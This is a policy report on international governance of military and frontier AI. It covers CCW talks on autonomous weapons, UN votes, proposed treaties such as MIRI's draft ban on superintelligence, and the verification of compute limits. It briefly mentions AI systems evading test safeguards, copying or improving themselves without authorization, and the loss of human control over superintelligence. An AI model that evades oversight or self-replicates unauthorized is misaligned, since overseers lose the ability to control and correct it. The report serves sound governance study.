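The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons likely to cause needless suffering or hit civilians indiscriminately. Its members add a protocol for each type of weapon. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely, so the CCW can act early. But blinding lasers had little military value, whereas autonomy is useful in almost every kind of weapon.

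A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), made up largely of diplomats, has met since 2017. Its recent task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (CCW, 2025). Because the group works by consensus, any party can block a decision. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the options before the group have ranged from a binding treaty to no new law.

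Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a proposal for a new protocol from fourteen governments, including Argentina, Nigeria, Kazakhstan and the Philippines. Its *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists rival draft articles, based on existing law, from governments including Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. The chair of the Group of Governmental Experts worked toward a single text, called the "rolling text" because delegates kept revising it.

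The December 2025 version has two tiers, the first of which is a set of bans. Armies may not use autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that nobody could use in line with international humanitarian law (IHL, the law on conduct in war). They also may not use an autonomous weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Governments may not make or stockpile weapons that cannot comply, apart from a few for training and countermeasures.

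The second tier allows all other autonomous weapons, with conditions. Governments "should" limit the types of target, the area, the length of the mission and the number of attacks. They should make sure a person can switch the weapon off in time, and that it cannot significantly change its own mission by learning while in use. A human should also assess whether its use is legal.

Most of the first tier repeats existing law, since IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons whatever their technology. The clause on effects is more useful because it addresses the risk that a machine learning system will behave unpredictably in conditions its designers never tested. The second tier is more specific than current law, but the word "should" makes it advisory.

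One condition is that governments should restrict autonomous weapons to attacking "military objects". Enemy soldiers are not objects, so read literally, this would ban autonomous weapons that target people, which is what campaigners most want. But the clause's stated purpose is to protect civilians, and armies would probably read it more loosely.

The draft does not provide for inspectors. Each government would review its own weapons, investigate its own incidents, and decide whether to share its methods.

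### What did the November 2026 conference decide?

By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Those 66 were just over half the CCW's parties, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. In a CCW (2025) working paper, supporters had already called the draft "a sufficient basis" for finishing the group's task.

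On 5 September the group agreed on a text. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (AFP, 2026) called it a first step toward talks on a possible treaty, and reported that campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling. The decision on whether to negotiate passed to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

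The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 writing an international instrument, and governments will then decide whether it is binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol. The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Israel also opposed a binding mandate, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

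Supporters heavily outnumbered them. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the traditional guardian of international humanitarian law, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. The Swiss have a point, because the group previously had to produce only "elements" and now has to draft the instrument itself. But any of the countries that refused a binding mandate in 2026 can still refuse a binding text in 2028, and armies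 will have had two more years to grow dependent on these weapons.

The delay also means that governments will miss a well-known deadline. In 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked them to agree on binding rules by 2026. The two repeated the appeal in August, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). Three days after the conference, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the fighting beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

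### The General Assembly votes

Supporters do much better in the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. The Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table shows the votes in its First Committee, which handles disarmament.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
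| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

In October 2026 the number of states in favour rose again, to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Votes in the full Assembly differ somewhat because some delegations miss one vote or the other. The Assembly total in favour rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, according to a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

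The changes in how individual countries voted on the resolutions matter more than the totals. UN records show that Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger voted against in 2023, while China and Israel abstained. In December 2024 India abstained and North Korea joined Russia and Belarus in voting against, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). China and Israel abstained again, as did Ukraine, Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, none of which had abstained in committee the year before. All six have reason to fear the Russian army, and Ukraine was already using software to help its drones hit targets despite jamming.

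The largest change came in 2025, when the United States voted against the resolution after supporting it in the two previous years. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the resolution asked the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, but did not ban anything.

These resolutions have at least widened the discussion. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to every country for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. More than 60 UN members have no vote in Geneva because they do not belong to the CCW. Governments could also write a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for landmines.

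### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

In 2023 the United States issued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which covers all military AI, from weapons to software that sorts intelligence. Governments that endorse it say they will review the legality of AI weapons, test systems, train staff not to trust them blindly, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. They also say they will keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but no one outside these governments checks whether they keep any of these commitments.

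The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support for the summits' texts has fallen.

| Text | Who endorsed it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries, including the United States and China | Israel, which attended; Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
| US Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 countries by late 2024 | China, Russia and India |
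| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries, including the United States | China, which attended |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries that attended | The United States and China |

The text in The Hague was vague enough for both the United States and China to accept. Later texts were more specific, and the countries with the most advanced military AI dropped out. In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Politics in Washington had also changed, as Hegseth's "any lawful use" order had shown a few weeks earlier.

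The Netherlands had already taken military AI to the UN with a 2025 resolution that proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. It had 63 co-sponsors when it reached a UN committee, which approved it by 166 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Less than three years earlier, the United States had led the effort to write voluntary norms for military AI.

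### Is existing law enough?

Russia's claim that IHL already covers autonomous weapons is correct but incomplete. Under IHL, a commander may attack only military targets, may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and must take feasible precautions. These duties apply even to weapons that diplomats did not foresee when they wrote the rules. A commander who releases a drone that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already breaking the law.

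Those who prefer existing law also make practical arguments. A machine does not shoot out of fear or revenge, and it can wait for a better look because it has no life to lose. When jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, software that finishes the attack may hit the intended vehicle instead of letting the drone crash into something else. A ban might also restrain only the governments that obey it. A software update can make a piloted drone autonomous, so a rival could cheat without building anything an outsider would notice.

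Most governments at the Review Conference replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The rule on excessive harm, for example, requires a commander to weigh a particular attack against the harm to civilians likely to be nearby. If a weapon searches for six hours and then chooses its own target, the commander who approved the search has not weighed that attack and may not know about a school bus that has stopped beside the target since launch.

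Assigning responsibility is also difficult. Courts generally convict someone of a war crime only if that person meant to do wrong or knowingly took the risk. When a machine makes a mistake that nobody foresaw, the programmer, the officer and the operator may all be innocent in this sense. The rolling text states that people remain responsible because they cannot transfer responsibility to machines, but it does not specify which person is responsible.

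The supporters of a treaty seem to have the better legal argument. IHL gives commanders general duties but does not specify how long or over how wide an area a weapon may search before those duties are broken. Where the law is vague, each army interprets it for itself, which is partly why Anthropic refused to accept "all lawful uses" as a sufficient limit. If opponents are right that IHL already requires human judgment, they would give up little by writing down what it requires.

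Their argument about cheating is harder to answer. A treaty could still change how law-abiding armies buy and use weapons, and it would give soldiers and engineers a clear reason to refuse an order. But a government in a war for survival would probably use its own autonomous drones if it expected its enemy to cheat.

### The encyclical's criteria

Leo XIV goes further than the Geneva draft, saying in paragraph 198 that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems, because moral judgment involves conscience and cannot be reduced to calculation. He also worries in paragraph 197 that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible", and so less of a last resort, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate machine.

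Paragraph 199 sets out three criteria:

- **Responsibility.** The chain of responsibility must be identifiable and verifiable, and must include those who design, train, authorize and use the technology.
- **Time for moral judgment.** Speed and efficiency should never be the supreme motive for an irreversible decision in war.
- **Protection of civilians.** Target selection must not confuse combatants with noncombatants, and technology that lets people attack without seeing human faces lowers the moral threshold of conflict.

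In paragraph 200 Leo draws practical requirements from these criteria. Investigators must be able to reconstruct how a military system reached a decision, and lethal decisions must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The international framework he wants would also protect civilians and the infrastructure they need to survive.

The criterion about time is the most useful addition. It would rule out the 20-second approvals that the Israeli officers described, even though a person made each one. The Geneva description of an autonomous weapon would not cover those approvals. But Leo does not explain how his rule applies to weapons that have to act within seconds. He could probably accept a gun that shoots down missiles, since its target is not a person, but the Harpy would be harder to justify because the radars it attacks usually have crews.

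The Holy See can press these views directly in Geneva because it is a full party to the CCW, whereas at the UN it is only an observer. The CCW works by consensus, so the Holy See's agreement counts as much as that of the United States. It can use that power only to block a weak text, because a strong one would also need the other parties' agreement.

### Would the draft restrain any weapon now in use?

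Suppose every government accepted the December 2025 draft as binding law. The table applies it to several kinds of system.

| System | What the person does | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | Switches on automatic mode | Covered and allowed |
| Harpy drone | Chooses the area and launches it | Covered and allowed, with limits on area and time |
| Drone with automatic final approach | Chooses the target; software steers the last stretch | Probably not covered |
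| Software that lists people to attack | Approves each name | Not covered |
| Drone that searches a town for fighters by itself | Launches it | Covered; forbidden if it cannot tell fighters from civilians |

None of the first four would have to leave service. The fifth might, but IHL already forbids it under the same condition, and its owner would be the first to judge whether it complied. An army might have to shorten a Harpy's search or confine it to a smaller area, which would be a real restraint, but most armies could probably claim that they already comply.

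An army could also escape the draft's special rules by adding a person who approves each target at a glance, because the draft counts a weapon as autonomous only if no operator intervenes. International humanitarian law would still require the army to do everything feasible to verify the target, but the draft's more specific conditions would not apply. A better definition would depend on what the person knows and how long they have to decide. The US Political Declaration does cover software that lists targets, but it is voluntary.

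The expert group could close this gap in 2027 and 2028, though its mandate concerns autonomous weapons and several major powers will resist anything wider. The texts governments have agreed on so far describe good practice for weapons they already have and prohibit almost nothing they were planning to build.

### Nuclear command

Promises about nuclear weapons are closer to a clear red line. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States put similar wording in the first draft of its Political Declaration in February 2023, but left it out of the final version that November. The Seoul blueprint included such wording again, but China declined to endorse it. Two months later, Xi made a narrower statement with Biden in Lima.

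The difference in wording matters because the Lima statement covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", while "informing" also covers the warnings on which a leader would base that decision. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. If an AI system had filtered the data and reported an attack to Moscow with great confidence, a human would still have decided whether to launch, as the Lima wording requires, but would have had only minutes to question the warning.

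In 2025 the UN's First Committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which include early warning. The Arms Control Association reported that the vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and that the United States and Russia both voted against. The resolution had much less support than a separate one on military AI in general. A government can sincerely intend to keep the launch decision in human hands and still refuse to discuss its warning systems, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. But AI is most likely to enter nuclear command first through those systems, and no agreement between nuclear rivals yet covers them.

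## What new agreements and institutions have been proposed?

Researchers, campaigners and a few company heads have proposed AI agreements much stricter than any that governments have signed. Most of the proposals date from 2023 or later, and several copy an existing institution. The table compares six of the proposals.

| Design | What it limits | Who decides | Who enforces | When it takes effect |
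|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate like the IAEA | Projects above a set level of capability or computing power | Member states and the agency | Inspectors report; governments punish | When states found the agency |
| Joint laboratory | Advanced AI built anywhere else | Member states together | Each member, on its own territory | When members adopt a moratorium |
| Certification of countries | Civilian AI from countries with weak rules | An international standards body | Certified countries, through trade bans | Country by country |
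| Red lines | Listed uses and abilities of AI | Governments, advised by scientists | National regulators, with an international body to check | Campaigners asked for the end of 2026 |
| Conditional treaty | Large models that auditors find too risky | AI safety institutes | Governments | Audits begin at once; a halt follows only a bad result |
| Ban on premature superintelligence | All large training runs and some research | The United States and China | Member states, by force if necessary | On entry into force, with chips registered within 120 days |

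### An inspectorate

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, wrote in May 2023 that superintelligence projects would probably need "something like an IAEA". The agency they proposed would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how widely a developer could release a model. António Guterres said a month later that he favoured such an agency.

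The International Atomic Energy Agency had little to enforce at first. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that governments approved the agency's statute in 1956 and expanded its mandate through the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. An AI agency could also start small, by collecting reports and visiting laboratories that invite it, and begin enforcing limits later.

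Critics object that thieves can copy an AI model but not uranium. OpenAI's leaders partly anticipated this by suggesting that the agency track computing power and energy use, which are physical. They also addressed fears of a world censor by proposing that the agency deal only with threats to humanity's existence and leave each country to decide what an AI may say. The UN's advisory body on AI considered an agency in 2024 but did not recommend founding one yet.

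### A joint laboratory

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, in 2023. Member states would build advanced AI together in one highly secure laboratory and ban its development everywhere else. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty includes a similar "Joint AI Safety Laboratory", which would also research how to make AI safe.

People often call such plans a "CERN for AI", but the name also covers much milder ideas. For example, in 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI research council modeled on CERN, which would pool Europe's resources but not restrain anyone.

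MAGIC's monopoly could become the danger it was meant to prevent. Its designers reply that member states would support it collectively and share its benefits fairly. This addresses how the benefits would be divided, but not who would direct the AI systems or what would happen if the host country seized the facility.

Some supporters of strict limits reject the idea of an international laboratory for a different reason. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that nobody, including an international team, knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. Scholefield and colleagues would hold such a laboratory to the same rules as companies. Miotti himself emphasized prohibition in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

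### Certified countries

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's regulators enforced them. Companies would need a licence to train models above a compute threshold (Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP). Cloud providers could refuse to rent computing power to anyone without a licence. To keep its certificate, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

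Aviation already works partly like this. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's regulator did not meet international safety standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. The United States only had to control access to its own airports, without inspecting every Mexican aircraft or governing Mexico's airlines.

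AI products are harder to stop at a border than aircraft. A German carmaker might use parts that a supplier designed with an uncertified model, and customs officers could not tell by looking. The larger difficulty is that few countries could afford to stop trading with the United States or China if either refused certification. Scholefield and colleagues rightly point out that the incentive would be powerful if those two adopted the scheme, but getting them to adopt it is the hardest step.

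Trager and colleagues chose trade as the means of enforcement partly because Hoffman's team found that trade and finance treaties usually work. The inference is a little loose, since those treaties govern trade itself, while the proposed one would use trade to enforce rules about AI. Countries can begin without a world treaty. The EU's AI Act already bars AI systems that break its rules from the European market.

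Scientists from China and Western countries have endorsed a similar measure. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), calls for governments to register large training runs. Countries would get access to global markets only if their domestic rules met global standards.

### The red lines campaign

Two research and advocacy groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several leading Chinese researchers. Another signatory is Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, which had failed to publish the safety framework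 it promised in Seoul.

The organizers give examples of red lines on uses and on behaviours. Lines on uses would forbid people from, for example, delegating a nuclear launch to AI, using it for mass surveillance, or deceiving users into thinking they are talking to a human. Lines on behaviours would forbid systems that can, for example, help people make weapons of mass destruction, or copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorization.

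The obvious weakness of the proposed lines is their vagueness. The line on self-improvement, for instance, applies only when no human has explicitly authorized it. A company that told its AI to design a better successor would have authorized it, so the rule would permit the process that many signatories fear most. A stricter line might bar companies from letting AI run more than a set share of their research, but someone would have to define and measure that share.

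The organizers reply that they do not endorse any specific red lines, and that scientists and diplomats should define them together. They report that six risks came up independently at each of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This shows some agreement on which risks to address, at least among people who attend such workshops. But diplomats in Geneva have agreed for more than a decade that autonomous weapons should be addressed, and they still have no binding rule.

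Under the campaign's enforcement plan, a treaty would harmonize the rules, national regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations, and an independent body like the IAEA would verify compliance. The organizers had hoped governments would endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit and define them at the Geneva Dialogue. Neither happened, and by early December 2026 the campaign was about to miss its deadline.

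Its signatories include former presidents and ministers but no governments. The organizers count US Vice President Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails. That is hard to reconcile with Vance's speech in Paris or his government's rejection of global governance.

### A treaty that halts training only when tests find danger

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would leave most AI development alone. Governments would set a compute threshold, and AI safety institutes would periodically examine every model above that threshold during training, with access to the model's internal workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and the United States and China would both have to join.

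Suppose a company is halfway through training a model, and testers find that it can guide an untrained person through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. The institute would report this, and training would stop until the company persuaded the institute that the risk was acceptable. If the tests found nothing, the company would lose little more than the time the tests took.

Such a treaty depends on tests that do not yet work well. Scholefield and colleagues admit that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score considerably, and that nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. To compensate, Scholefield and colleagues would add audits of each company's security and management, and let institutes demand a full safety case.

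With tests this weak, much depends on whether developers must prove safety or regulators must prove danger. Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to show that a model is safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that regulators will have to show that it is dangerous, and suggests convincing tests such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Developers would probably fail to prove safety to a high standard today, so requiring it would turn the conditional treaty into an immediate halt. If institutes had to prove danger instead, they might not manage it until after an accident. Scholefield and colleagues lean toward requiring proof of safety, since they write that institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, but they don't say how much evidence would be enough.

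MIRI's researchers object that a halt triggered by test results comes too late, because the dangerous model already exists by then and someone may steal or misuse it. The case for the conditional treaty is mainly political. Scholefield and colleagues expect the public to demand limits only after concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents and governments to have the means to carry out a pause ready.

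### A full draft: MIRI's ban on premature superintelligence

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has written the most detailed of these designs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until the world can do so safely, which might take decades. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can safely test for that, the draft treats any unauthorized training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

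| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek would be barred from retraining V3, released in December 2024, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models were already above the ceiling. Anyone can download many of these, so Scher and colleagues do not try to recall them. Their limit on further training is meant to prevent large upgrades.

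Scholefield and colleagues review other proposals that set different thresholds. The earlier example of a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP shows the difference.

| Proposal | Relevant threshold | What happens to this model |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ FLOP | Below the compute threshold |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer needs a licence |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ FLOP | Only the joint laboratory may train it |
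| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP | Only the joint laboratory may train it, and nobody may exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train it |

The differences arise partly because the groups disagree about how dangerous AI is, and partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues therefore chose a cautious number, which they call a guess. A technical body could allow larger training runs for safe purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

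Members would have 120 days to find and register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, but only in facilities open to inspectors. Members would also monitor the factories that make new chips.

The number 16 follows from the compute limits. In training, an H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could therefore cross the lower limit fairly easily but would find it impractical to cross the upper one.

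The draft also restricts research, because that protection would not last if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall 27-fold in three years, and the same 16 chips could match today's two-year training run in about 27 days.

The restrictions would cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. A technical division would sort this research into work that may continue under supervision and work that nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Each country would create an agency to enforce the rules, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers.

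Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. A ban on publishing ideas about machine learning would face the same constitutional challenge and affect far more researchers.

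The governing body would be an Executive Council that must act by consensus, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council would appoint the head of the technical body and could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them. A French university that wanted to train a model above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

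A council of two matches where the power over AI lies and can act faster than an assembly of 190. But it would be hard to persuade other countries to accept rules they could not change. And because the Council works by consensus and must approve surprise inspections, China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on routine monitoring and each side's intelligence services to make up for blocked inspections.

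Members of the agreement would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. If a country or company still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A member would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not use an attack to take territory or change a regime. The Council would review each action, but the consensus rule would let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

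Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Their reading stretches the article, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many international lawyers reject a right to attack over a danger that is not yet imminent. Leo's encyclical also warns against this kind of preventive force. Scher and colleagues answer that countries would take such action anyway if they felt threatened enough, and that written conditions make it more predictable and harder to abuse. Even so, a country that had not signed would face attack under rules it had not accepted.

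Leaving would be harder than under any agreement most governments have signed. A member would have to give twelve months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving, and the other members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

### Would a halt cost too much?

A long halt would give up whatever the next generations of AI could have done, perhaps including cures for diseases that kill millions of people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, along with losses to industry and the end of America's lead. They reply that people could keep using existing models, and that no other industry would accept even a 10% chance of killing everyone. The reply is strong for readers who accept that estimate, but someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand, or thinks a five-year pause would remove most of it, has much less reason to accept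 decades without better AI.

They also face the objection that registering chips and monitoring researchers would help authoritarian governments. They reply that the present course is worse, because a handful of people at one company could end up controlling a superintelligence. This comparison is plausible, but researchers would still have no protection in a country that used the agreement as a pretext to spy on its critics.

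Another weakness of the draft agreement is that it controls training closely but mostly lets people run existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. This weakness has grown as developers have released far stronger models. An agreement signed now would probably also have to restrict what people do with existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

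They do not expect governments to accept the whole plan at once, so they sketch a path in stages. It begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The second stage would add secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and binding limits would come later. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but the two governments have not made the first stage's promise about cyberattacks.

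### The proposals of 2026 and the governments behind them

Much of the newer work proposes smaller steps. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes laws that each country could pass by itself. Companies would need a licence before developing a system and again before releasing it. Executives would face criminal liability for significant harm, and countries would exclude companies that failed basic safety requirements. Aguirre would also halt development of AI that builds better AI.

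On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits that rival laboratories would share (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits would cap how far AI may surpass human abilities, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. The cap could rise as safety techniques improved. But there is no agreed way to measure how far a system surpasses people, and companies can loosen limits they set themselves, as Anthropic did in February.

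No government appears to have endorsed any of the six designs in full. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, came closest on 21 September, when they published an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases of AI systems evading test safeguards. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the leaders asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body.

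Accounts differ on how many countries signed. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands. Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the European Commission a day later. Aguirre's figure of 22 countries may come from counting leaders, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

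These governments are closer to the inspectorate design than to a joint laboratory or a halt, because an oversight body could grow into an inspectorate. But the appeal does not bind them, and the day after its launch President Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no country, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. The conditional treaty would need both testing and warnings, as well as a promise by governments in advance to stop a training run when the results are bad.

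## Could anyone check that an AI agreement was being kept?

Governments can already find most very large AI data centres, at home or abroad, but they cannot yet confirm what the chips inside are doing without trusting the owner. They could therefore fairly soon verify a freeze on building such data centres, but a rule that capped only the largest training runs would need monitoring equipment that today exists mostly as designs and prototypes.

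MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a study by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart lists what a verifier would want to know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the job into two checks. Inspectors would have to confirm that what a country declares is true and within the rules, and that the country has left nothing out. The second check is much harder because inspectors would be looking for something that may not exist.

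### Why count chips?

A developer needs data, algorithms and computing power to train a model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace, but computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects, and a large training run takes thousands of them. Few companies can make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that goes with them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

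The number of chips in a training run follows from a simple formula:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × seconds)

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) per second. Developers often get around 40% of that speed in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over a hundred days (8.64 million seconds) needs 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶), or about 29,000 chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time needs about 290.

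Each chip accounts for roughly 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the servers, network equipment and cooling is included. The larger run would therefore draw about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes, and the smaller one about 0.4 megawatts. (The overhead factors that Epoch AI, a research group, uses would put the figure per chip nearer 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts, which does not change the comparison much.)

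Newer chips make both runs smaller. Nvidia planned to release its Rubin chip in the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia lists 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt data centre, with a combined speed of 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. That works out at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and 2.5 kilowatts per chip.

| Run lasting 100 days | H100-type chips | Power | Rubin chips | Power |
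|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | 7,200 | 18 MW |
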